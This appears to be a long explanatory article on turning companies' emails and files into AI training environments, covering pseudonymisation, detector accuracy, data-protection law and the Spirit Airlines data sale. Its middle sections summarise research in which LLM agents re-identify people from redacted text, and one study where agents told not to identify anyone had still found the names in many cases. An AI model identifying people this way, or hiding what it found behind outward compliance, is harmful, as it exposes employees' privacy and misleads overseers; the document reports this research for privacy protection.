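The software first has to find the identifiers. Keller appears under her full name in the email, as MK in the ticket, and as both in the metadata. According to *PIIBench* (2026), which assembles test data for identifier detectors, simple rules can catch email addresses and phone numbers because they follow patterns, but fail on names in free text, job titles in prose and usernames in logs.

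Every form of Keller's name then becomes the matching form of Anna Brandt. Anyone with the list that pairs the two names could reverse the process, so Ooak would have to guard the list or delete it. Deleting it is safer, but Ooak could then no longer be sure of giving Keller the same substitute if the wholesaler later licensed another year of records.

Here the software has moved every date back 13 weeks. The ticket still opens the day after the email, and the days of the week are unchanged, so a grader can check whether someone replied within two working days. But the end of March now falls on 30 December, which would confuse an agent doing the quarterly accounts. Anyone who can match a single email to a dated public event can also undo the shift for the whole archive.

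Proprietary details need the same consistency. If the software multiplies every price by 1.2, the invoices still add up, but changing each price at random creates errors that the grader may penalise an agent for correctly spotting.

Ooak's staff then look for identifying details that the software left in, such as a message congratulating Brandt on winning the Lyon marathon. Finally, the wholesaler inspects a sample and decides whether to approve the release.

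### Links that train agents and identify people

Ooak Data advertises that it transforms names, dates and proprietary content while preserving structure and relationships. It says the material it captures includes organisation charts. An agent training on a wholesaler's records needs these to learn, for example, that large orders go to the head of purchasing for approval. But if the wholesaler has only one head of purchasing, the job title could identify that person even after the name is changed.

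| Substitute name | Role | Office | Start date | Employees who match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Brandt | Head of purchasing | Lyon | March 2019 | 1 on role alone |
| Paul Weiss | Sales representative | Lille | June 2021 | 24 on role, 6 with office, 1 with start date |
| Nora Lind | Warehouse worker | Lyon | September 2022 | 60 on role, 35 with office, 4 with start date |

A LinkedIn profile often gives all three facts. Shifting Weiss's start date to March 2021 would protect him only if another Lille representative had started at about that time. Lind is harder to identify, unless an email mentions that she is the union representative.

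Using the same substitute name throughout makes each mistake more serious. If one reply to Anna Brandt begins "Thanks Marta", the reader learns who wrote every message under Brandt's name. Ooak could limit the damage by giving Keller a new substitute name in each email thread, but an agent could then no longer tell that the person who reported the missing lamps also filed the claim.

The content of messages can be revealing too. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes an experiment on the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Researchers gave a language model each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people they wrote to. The model inferred private relationships from everyday details that replacing the names would not have removed.

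### How much the detectors miss

A detector that finds 99% of one million identifiers misses 10,000. If all of these were names of the wholesaler's 200 employees, spread evenly, each employee's real name would appear 50 times. The detector would have to find more than 99.98% of the identifiers to bring that average below one.

Real misses are less evenly spread, because a detector that fails to recognise a rare surname tends to miss it repeatedly. They therefore expose fewer people and are easier to fix, since one search for the surname will find the rest. A staff directory also helps by supplying names to search for, though it won't list clients, job applicants or an employee's children.

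Even 99% looks optimistic for unfamiliar text. OpenAI (2026) tested Privacy Filter, its free detection model, on several collections of artificial text. The model found 98% of the personal data in its main benchmark but only 79.5% in a set of legal and medical questions, which included unusual kinds of account number. Further training on a tenth of the available examples from that set raised the figure to 96%. A vendor could therefore find much more of the personal data by adapting its detector to each supplier's records, but someone would first have to label examples from them. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

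The model also relies heavily on context. It found 92% of phone numbers when the words just before them explained what they were, but 32% when the numbers stood alone, as they often do in a chat between colleagues.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, separately tested Privacy Filter on 32 datasets. The filter found 84% of the personal data in English customer support messages but only 49% in English financial documents, where it recognised formatted account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits. Uppala counted only exact matches, so finding a street but missing the postcode scored as a complete miss, and the filter would hide more of the personal data in the financial documents than the 49% suggests. False alarms were also common. More than half of what the filter flagged in the support messages did not exactly match anything labelled as personal data, and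 a vendor that replaced all of it could damage the records.

Office chat is often untidy, which makes personal data harder to detect. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared three detectors on 100 tidy examples and 560 with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The share of personal data found fell from 85% to 71% for spaCy, from 89% to 78% for Microsoft's Presidio, and from 92% to 79% for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen missed 22% of the names in the untidy text, while spaCy missed only 5% but doesn't look for phone numbers. The researchers built all their examples from templates, so the percentages may not carry over to a real company's chats, but the detectors' different weaknesses are a good reason to combine them, as the researchers recommend.

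Detectors can miss even identifiers that have a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, tested four widely used detectors on documents containing American Social Security numbers. The best found 97% of these documents and the worst 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information the researchers wanted to record, so they marked the documents by hand.

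Vendors may also disagree about what counts as personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) found that public datasets differ on whether to include business phone numbers and the last four digits of a credit card. Two vendors could both advertise 99% and leave quite different information in the records. A supplier should ask vendors for their list of categories and for results on the supplier's own files.

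### What a clean sample can show

Ooak's staff review every dataset, but they probably can't read every message. If the wholesaler's 200 employees each send 20 messages a day, 250 days a year, they produce a million messages a year. Reading those at 20 seconds each would take about 5,600 hours. Ooak says it needs three weeks to build an environment, and in that time its whole staff of 30, working 35 hours a week, has 3,150 hours. Its reviewers must read samples or rely on software to pick out messages for them to check.

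Checking a random sample of documents can give an upper limit on the leak rate. If a share *p* of documents contains a leak, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 documents, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If a sample of 1,000 has no leaks, the leak rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, but a million documents could still include about 3,000 with leaks.

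Dividing three by the number of documents in a sample with no leaks gives an approximate upper limit on the leak rate. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which presents a tool that swaps personal details for realistic substitutes, reports no leaks in 1,124 test queries. This is a good result, but it is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.27%, and that limit applies only to queries like those tested. To lower the limit to 0.01%, or 100 documents in a million, a supplier would need to find no leaks in 30,000 documents. Reading them would take about 170 hours, which is affordable on a $300,000 licence.

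The supplier's employees should review the documents, because they will recognise a colleague from a nickname or an old project. But a reviewer who reads documents one at a time can still miss what they reveal together. One email might place an employee in Lyon, another might mention her start date, and a third her role. Each email would pass review on its own, so the supplier also needs to test whether someone can identify people from the whole collection.

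### Identifying people with language models

Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans. Matching such facts to people used to require either structured data or a patient investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) showed that an AI agent can now do this from ordinary writing.

Researchers collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

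Lermen and colleagues also used interviews that the AI lab Anthropic had conducted with scientists and partly redacted before publication. Their agent identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as they could verify by hand. Tianshi Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists in the same collection by matching the projects they described to published papers (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026).

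Wen and Li (2026) measured success more precisely in *AgentDoxx*. They had a language model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best identified 48% of the people. For six of the combinations with search enabled, 89% to 97% of high-confidence guesses were correct, so an attacker could discard the less confident guesses and trust most of the rest.

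Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had already identified the person. After Presidio masked the names and similar identifiers, the attackers' average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one attacker still succeeded in 85% of the interviews. Masking left in place phrases that combined a role with a project and a period of time, and a project ticket contains much the same combination.

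The researchers got better results by replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones, which lowered the attackers' average success rate to 34%. Some attackers noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors and kept their original candidate. Altering dates and client names could therefore help protect people in company records, but an attacker with enough true details might disregard the false ones.

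Altered records can also become less protective after release, because newer models may be better at identifying people and a supplier can't make further changes to a copy that a lab already has. On the unaltered versions of those 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, used web search to identify 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. They are different classes of model, so age alone doesn't account for the gap.

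None of these experiments used company records. The people in them had also left unusually clear public traces. The forum users had linked their own profiles, and Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. A warehouse worker with no online profile would be harder to find. An attacker would also need access to the records, which Ooak licenses to labs and doesn't publish.

In other respects, company records are easier to attack. Each of Wen and Li's interviews contains about 800 words of answers, while a manager's mailbox may hold ten years of work. Once an attacker knows which firm the records came from, the search narrows from everyone online to between 50 and 500 people. Disguising the firm therefore matters as much as disguising its employees, and an unusual product or a well-known client may reveal it.

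### What a trained model may repeat

The lab's model might repeat something from the records even if nobody at the lab tries to identify anyone. Researchers have extracted training text, including contact details, from OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and from a commercial chatbot just by prompting them. *TRAP* (2026) reports that models leak personal information at higher rates after further training on a specialised dataset.

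*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it occurs in the training data, and that removing duplicates substantially reduces this risk. Office email is full of duplicates, because replies quote earlier messages and people end every message with the same signature. A phone number the detector missed in one signature could appear thousands of times. A vendor can remove signatures and quoted text without losing much of the record of the workflow.

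Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to reveal personal data it learned earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees before and after training them on factual questions that contained no email addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 31 of the 200 correctly before the training and 74 afterwards. It refused equally often both times, so measuring refusals would not have revealed the change.

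Models sometimes appear to have memorised an email address that they only guessed, as anyone could guess jane.smith@gmail.com for Jane Smith. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave correct addresses for about 0.1% of prompts. Of its 276 correct answers, 253 were Gmail addresses, and these overlapped heavily with the wording of the prompts. This is reason to distrust simple counts of leaked addresses, but guessing doesn't explain Zhang and Mireshghallah's result. They excluded addresses that followed common patterns, and the models never produced any of the 100 fictional addresses they used as a control.

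The Enron emails are public, and the models had learned the addresses before the experiment began. An agent in a training environment instead reads the records while it works, and reinforcement learning usually trains the model on text it wrote itself, such as its searches and replies. This should limit memorisation, although the model could still memorise a name that it often copies into successful replies. If the licence allows it, a lab could also use the records as ordinary training text, which would be riskier.

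Pseudonymisation helps here, because a model that repeats an invented name such as Anna Brandt harms nobody. The remaining danger comes from real names that were missed and from distinctive facts, such as an unusual contract clause. To test for memorisation, a supplier could plant a few invented sentences, called canaries, in its records and later check whether the lab's public model can complete them. If the model completes one, it has memorised it, but a failure proves little, because a model that cannot reproduce a passage may still answer questions about it.

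### Stronger methods and what they cost

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compares several anonymization methods on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, each of which an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. Three different models tried to re-identify the interviewee from each rewritten interview. The paper measures the usefulness of the rewritten interviews as the share of 4,758 combinations of facts about the interviewees' backgrounds and answers that another model could still recover.

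| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names and similar identifiers | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| AURA, a rewriting method that adapts to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differential privacy, strongest setting tested | 0 | 0.0% |
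| Differential privacy, weakest setting tested | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

AURA, which the researchers developed, first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify the speaker. It rewrites the interview repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those details, then marks the passages that changed. It generates several replacements for those passages and chooses the version that reveals least. If versions tie, it chooses the one that keeps the most information. AURA offers the best compromise in the table between privacy and keeping information, but it still loses about a quarter of the information.

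That loss could be worse in company records. An interview remains readable if "40 desk lamps" becomes "several dozen fixtures", but a grader couldn't check an order against the vaguer wording. The rewriting would also have to make the same change in the email, ticket and spreadsheet. Li and colleagues tested single interviews, so their results don't show how well AURA would keep linked records consistent.

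Differential privacy adds randomness to limit how much an output can reveal about the original. The version tested replaces words at random, and a number called epsilon controls the strength of the protection. For any two possible original words, the probability of producing a given replacement can differ by a factor of at most *e* raised to the power epsilon. The strongest setting tested was an epsilon of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. That is a fairly loose guarantee, yet the replacements destroyed all the information the researchers measured. This method would be a poor choice for records in which an order number has to match across three files. A lab could instead add noise during training, which limits what the model memorises but leaves the records readable to anyone who has them.

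Ooak could also remove or merge rare roles. If Brandt became one of several "managers" in a "regional office", her title would no longer identify her. But companies deliberately give important approvals to one person, and an agent can't learn when to consult the head of purchasing if the records no longer contain one. Merging works better for the 24 sales representatives, but they were already less exposed.

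Another possibility is to write a synthetic company based on the real one, with new people, clients and orders, so that no character corresponds exactly to an employee. But the writer, human or AI, would also have to invent the outcomes, so the lab would lose the link to what actually happened. A model trained on the real records to generate new ones might also reproduce some of the originals.

Keeping the data in a closed environment preserves all the detail. The lab's agent would work on servers that Ooak or the supplier controls, without web search, and the lab would never receive the files. This makes theft and casual searching harder. But the lab needs a log of the agent's work for training, and the log contains whatever the agent read or wrote. Blocking web search isn't a complete defence either, since three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified 15% to 28% of people from memory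 alone.

Telling the agent not to identify anyone is cheaper than removing identities from the records. In Wen and Li's experiment, such an instruction reduced the agent's average success at identifying people to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where the agent withheld a name, it had already found that name in its search results. A lab that relied on the instruction would need to check the agent's logs for names as well as its answers.

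### Whether "how" can be separated from "who"

Vouteau replied to Butcher that the labs care about how people work, not who they are. This is plausible, because a model learns nothing useful from the head of purchasing being called Marta Keller. Ooak therefore has no commercial reason to keep her name.

However, how people work depends on their positions. An agent that needs an order approved must know who has the authority, who reports to whom and which client the order concerns. Ooak Data advertises this context as one of the selling points of its records. The lab doesn't need Keller's name, but it needs her role, and in a firm of 200 her role identifies her. A thief or a curious employee could work out who she is, even though the labs have no interest in doing so.

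Vouteau's answer is even weaker on commercial secrets, which Butcher also raised. If the records are valuable because they show how a company works, the lab is paying for the company's know-how, and replacing employees' names doesn't hide it.

Before a release, Ooak could test its protection by giving an agent with web search all the records under each substitute name, asking it to identify the person, and having the supplier check the answers. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, testing all 200 employees would cost $200 to $800, though long mailboxes would probably cost more. The supplier should then repeat the test with the agent told which firm the records came from, since an attacker may already know that. Ooak could merge the roles of anyone the agent identified, or leave out their mailboxes, before any lab received the data. Ooak has not published the results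 of such a test.

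## What employees, clients and the law can require

A company can license only the rights it holds in its records. Employees, clients and outsiders also have rights in its emails and files. Removing identifying details can end some of their claims, because EU data protection law does not cover truly anonymous records. But the company is still bound by a promise to keep a client's plans secret, and it still does not own the copyright in someone else's report.

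### The parties to one email

Suppose Marta Keller, head of purchasing at the lighting wholesaler, writes to a colleague about the missing lamps. She quotes a message from the lamp maker's sales representative and mentions that a hotel chain needs the lamps for an unannounced refurbishment. She also attaches a market report the wholesaler bought from a consultancy.

| Party | Possible claim on the email | What the wholesaler's signature settles |
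|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler | Its own trade secrets and copyright | Everything |
| Keller and her colleague, even after they leave | Data protection, secrecy of personal messages, sometimes copyright | Only rights they have already signed over |
| The hotel chain | Confidentiality of its plans | Nothing, unless its contract allows disclosure |
| The sales representative | Data protection, copyright in the message | Nothing |
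| The consultancy | Copyright in the report | Nothing, unless its licence lets the wholesaler pass on copies |

A company can own its mail server without owning the copyright in the emails stored there. American employers generally own the copyright in what staff write as part of their jobs, but French law leaves it with the employee, except for software, unless a contract transfers it. Most office emails are too routine for copyright to matter much, but a ten-year archive will also contain designs, manuals and presentations. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, but this exception does not cover supplying the copies to a lab.

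Law firms and finance firms, which are among Ooak's suppliers, have the hardest version of this problem because most of their valuable records are about clients. In France, a lawyer's professional secrecy covers advice, correspondence and the rest of the case file. It has no time limit, breaking it is a crime, and the traditional view is that even the client cannot release the lawyer from it. American rules generally allow disclosure with the client's informed consent, but the firm would have to explain the licence to each client. Changing the names may not be enough, since anyone who followed a large merger could recognise the negotiations.

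French banks also have a legal duty of secrecy, which a customer can waive. American federal law limits how financial institutions share customers' personal information. Firms like these can still license records of their own purchasing, accounting or software faults. Ooak has not said which records its law and finance suppliers licensed, so outsiders cannot tell whether they involve clients.

### The EU's rules for a Paris vendor

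The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data that Ooak's Paris office handles, even if the records come from an American company. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and fewer fall on a processor, which handles data only on a controller's instructions. The wholesaler is the controller of its own email. Ooak might be a processor while it removes names on the wholesaler's instructions, but it is probably a controller if it decides what to build from the records and whom to sell it to.

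Each controller needs a legal basis. Consent is one option, but employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, and a refusal would leave gaps in every email thread they took part in. European regulators also consider consent unlikely to work for large-scale collection of training data, according to PPC Land (2026), though their guidance concerned material taken from the web.

The more likely legal basis is legitimate interests. The company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have told its members first and asked for their consent. The wholesaler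 could argue that earning a fee is a lawful interest and that removing names limits the harm. Its case would be stronger for purchase orders than for private chats, because employees would be unlikely to expect their employer to sell the chats.

The company must also justify using the records for a new purpose. Keller wrote her emails to buy lamps, and the GDPR allows a new use without consent only if it is compatible with the original purpose or a specific law permits it. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, what people would expect, how the new use could affect them and what safeguards there are.

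Anonymising the records first doesn't avoid these steps, because anonymisation is itself a use of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The EDPB presumes that the earlier legal basis carries over only if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. Preparing old emails for sale would probably fail that test. Deleting the originals immediately would help a company's case for legitimate interests, but the wholesaler still needs its inbox, though Ooak could at least delete its own raw copy.

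Data about health, religion and union membership get stronger protection, and legitimate interests alone cannot justify using such data. The EDPB cites a ruling against Meta that extends the stricter rules to a whole dataset if its sensitive and ordinary parts cannot be handled separately. A few emails about sick leave could complicate the licence for an entire mailbox. A company would be safer excluding the records of its personnel department, union representatives and company doctor before Ooak connects to any of its systems.

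The company must also tell employees about the new purpose before it starts using their data for it. Under the GDPR, it doesn't have to notify outside correspondents individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. Anyone can object to processing of their data based on legitimate interests, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Employees should be able to object before extraction, because finding and withdrawing one person's messages is much harder once a lab has trained on them.

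Sending personal data to the United States requires a further safeguard. The EU allows transfers to American companies that have joined the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. For a lab outside the framework, Ooak could use the European Commission's standard contract clauses and assess whether American surveillance law would undermine them. If Ooak's San Francisco office is a separate company, giving it access to raw files stored in Paris would also count as a transfer.

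### Personal for one company, anonymous for another

The most important ruling on pseudonymised records is the Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025. The case began in June 2017, when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, stepped in at Banco Popular Español. The SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, then sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice reversed the General Court and sent the case back.

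*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, whatever its content or effects. Pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the original controller's duty to disclose who will receive personal data depends on what it knew when it collected the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

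The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation shares the GDPR's definition of personal data. The ruling would probably have the following consequences for a licence like Ooak's.

| Party | Are the records personal data? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Yes, because it keeps the originals | It needs a legal basis and must tell employees who will receive the data |
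| Ooak | Yes while it holds raw records or the list of substitute names, and possibly afterwards | It must protect the records and justify its own uses of them |
| AI lab | Only if it has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone | If so, sending the records to the United States is a transfer of personal data |

A supplier therefore can't keep quiet about the sale just because the lab will receive only substitute names. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients, so a notice might refer to "developers of AI models" without naming the customers Ooak keeps secret. But an employee who formally asks for their data may be entitled to know the recipients' actual identities, because the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service that people who make such requests can generally demand them. No court appears to have settled how that applies when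 the data is anonymous to the recipient.

The difficult question is whether a lab could identify anyone. The chance must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. The EDPB counts searching the web and hiring another company among the possible means of identification. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified forum users for a few dollars each, so a lab would struggle to argue that identification is too expensive. The regulators also warn against relying on a "lack of motivation", because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. This weakens the legal value of Vouteau's answer that labs have no interest in who does the work.

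A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equal to a legal ban. Contracts can change, and the parties may ignore them. If a lab could realistically pass the records to someone able to identify Keller, the records would count as personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the lab too.

The draft guidance sets out three tests. Records can safely count as anonymous if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can link the records to information elsewhere, and nobody can infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fails one test is not automatically personal, but it needs further analysis. A mailbox gathered under the name Anna Brandt would fail the first test because everything she wrote in ten years forms a single, highly distinctive record.

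Anonymisation must work for every employee in the dataset. If the lab could identify the head of purchasing but none of the 60 warehouse workers, the whole dataset would count as containing personal data unless the lab handled her records separately. The regulators advise against describing data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable. Whether Ooak's processing can properly be called "anonymisation" depends on results the company has not published. The consultation on the guidance closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026), and the final text may differ.

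### Proposals to change the definition

The European Commission wants to relax these rules. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have written into the GDPR that information does not count as personal data for a company merely because someone else could identify the person it relates to. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

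Member states have since moved away from the Commission's version. A compromise draft of 3 September kept the general definition of personal data but added that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the existing definition, adds standards for pseudonymisation and clarifies when companies may lawfully train AI on personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

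Critics think the position gives AI companies too much. The headline of *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, called it "digital expropriation". Rudl (2026) wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments want to open personal data to AI training, often at the expense of privacy. According to a November item in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

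None of this is law yet. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and Parliament's negotiations paused after a split in its largest group, the European People's Party. A supplier signing a licence in December 2026 must follow the existing GDPR. Even the most permissive version of the reform would leave clients' confidentiality and other people's copyright unchanged.

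### Private messages and staff representatives in France

French employees have some privacy even on a company computer. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for employment disputes, ruled against Nikon, which had dismissed an engineer after reading files marked as personal. The court held that an employer cannot read an employee's personal messages without violating the secrecy of correspondence, even if it has banned private use of the computer. French courts have since presumed that messages on a work account are professional unless the employee has marked them as personal.

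That presumption helps an employer that needs to read a work email, but it does not establish that the employer may license the email to someone else. A filter can remove folders labelled "personnel", the French for "personal", but people rarely apply that label to a chat about a colleague's divorce. In June 2025 the same court confirmed that an employee's work emails are personal data, and that a former employee can ask for their contents and details such as dates and recipients.

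France's Labour Code also requires companies with at least 50 employees, the smallest size Ooak looks for, to inform and consult their elected works council about decisions on the company's organisation and general running. The duty explicitly covers new technology and tools that could monitor staff. The code doesn't mention selling old records for AI training, so a company might argue that a single extract doesn't change anyone's work. That argument would be weaker for a continuing licence under which new messages are copied every month.

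The council usually has one month to give an opinion, or two if it brings in an expert. It cannot veto the decision, but a court can suspend a project that management starts before the consultation ends, as a court in Nanterre did in February 2025 with a company's trial of AI tools. Waiting a month before signing a licence is less disruptive than a suspension like that.

### A lighter set of rules in the United States

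The United States has no general federal privacy law, and American employers can usually read and copy what staff write on company systems. Separate laws protect health records and some financial information. Union agreements and client contracts may add other limits.

California's privacy law goes further. It covers employees of larger businesses and treats data as de-identified only if nobody could reasonably link it to a particular person. The company must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind whoever receives the data to the same terms. Many American suppliers are too small for the law to apply or employ few Californians, so their staff may have to rely on whatever protections the licence includes.

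### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

The largest public test of these issues involves Spirit Airlines, which closed in May 2026 during its second bankruptcy. At an auction on 14 August, Google bid $10 million for the company's internal data, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

PPC Land found in the court filings that the lot included about 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million records from Microsoft Teams and some 30 million lines of software code. It also had records going back to 1986 on 175,658 employees, including 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms. Spirit held back 97.5 million customer profiles, its loyalty accounts and recordings of customer calls, but the operational data included about 190 million booking records.

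An investment banker for Spirit told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). This could only be true of the cleaned version, since the agreement required a contractor to remove personal information before delivery. Google would choose or approve the contractor and pay for the work, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The contractor also had to keep the links between records. Google could pass the data to any third party that also agreed not to re-identify anyone in it.

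The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, a union, filed an objection arguing that the agreement's privacy protections were designed for consumers, while a disproportionate share of the data concerned employees (Hong, 2026). The sale included time cards, travel records and tax forms but excluded customer profiles. The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' data (AirlineGeeks, *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*). It also warned that Google could use links preserved in the data to infer details the contractor had removed (CX Today, *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*).

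The complaint about consumers was mostly fair. The agreement did use California's standard for de-identification, and California law defines a "consumer" as any resident of the state, including an employee. But Spirit was based in Florida, so the wording left most of its staff with doubtful protection.

Shao reported that the pilots' union argued some safety records should stay confidential even with names removed, and 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale. The court postponed its decision from August to 9 September because of the flight attendants' complaint, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

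In the meantime micro1 offered $12.5 million. It promised to leave out sensitive employment material, keep the data in the United States, destroy the raw employment records after processing and pay for an independent review. Lucy Thomson, the privacy ombudsman appointed by the court to protect consumers' interests, said she would need more time to investigate micro1 if the court considered it as a buyer. The prospect of delay may have counted against micro1's higher bid, which failed for reasons that remain unclear. Thomson also disclosed on 8 September that Google had offered to narrow the personal data in the sale while they negotiated protection for passengers' details in Spirit's operational systems.

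Google then also agreed to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents, and promised not to re-identify anyone. An independent assessor, chosen together with the flight attendants' union, would have to review the de-identified data. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. On 17 November Judge Sean Lane approved the $10 million sale and found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with the applicable data protection laws.

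The approval is a limited precedent. The main objector had settled, so the judge did not have to rule on whether an employer may ever sell its staff's emails. He also applied American law. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft tests, Spirit's records could still count as personal data because of the links that make them useful.

Arjun Bhatnagar, chief executive of the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that employees still face a risk whenever someone copies, licenses or steals the data. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed to an inconsistency in Google's position. In competition cases, Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals by arguing that anonymising it is nearly impossible. Office emails differ from search queries, but long threads full of job titles and dates are no easier to anonymise.

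Lawyers at Patterson Belknap see a gap in bankruptcy law, particularly for employees, according to Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*. The ombudsman rules protect information people gave a company as customers. Spirit's staff got their strongest protections because a union noticed the sale in the court filings and had lawyers ready to object.

### What a private licence would leave out

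Nobody has to file a private licence with a court, so employees may never learn of it unless data protection law requires notice or their employer tells them. The licence would also lack most of the protections in the Spirit sale unless the supplier and vendor included them.

| Protection in the Spirit sale | In a private licence |
|---|---|
| Public record of the buyer, price and contents | Missing unless the parties publish them |
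| Hearing at which unions can object | Missing, though people in the EU can object to the company and complain to a regulator |
| Court-appointed ombudsman and a judge's approval | Missing, and a contract cannot create them |
| Exclusion of medical, drug-test, disciplinary and safety records and identity documents | Depends on the licence, though EU law restricts the use of health data anyway |
| Independent assessor chosen with the union | Missing unless the licence requires one |
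| Promise not to re-identify anyone | Missing unless the licence includes it and Ooak passes it on to the lab |

Ooak lets a supplier refuse the release but has not described a similar role for employees or clients, though the supplier is free to involve them. The licence could let staff representatives choose the assessor and see the list of excluded records. It could also give employees the right to enforce the ban on re-identification. Otherwise they may have to rely on their employer to sue, and an employer that has already been paid may have little reason to.

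The cost of an independent review is an obstacle for small deals. A $50,000 review would equal 0.5% of Google's $10 million but a third of a $150,000 licence. Several suppliers could share one assessor to check Ooak's general method, but someone would still have to test each company's records because the identifying details differ.

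## Building a training environment from company records

To train an agent on an archive of licensed emails and files, a vendor has to turn part of it into an environment where the agent can act, make mistakes and start again. Ooak hasn't published any of its environments, so the example below is invented, but its parts match those of published designs.

### A delivery that was 20 lamps short

Suppose the lighting wholesaler orders 500 wall lamps from Norvik, the substitute name for its lamp maker, and 480 arrive. The evidence of the shortfall is spread across four programs.

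| When | Where | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Order system | Order 7731: 500 wall lamps from Norvik at €30 each, due 3 May |
| 3 May, 9:10 | Warehouse log | Nora Lind counts in 480 lamps |
| 3 May, 9:25 | Order system | A clerk copies the delivery note and enters 500 lamps as received |
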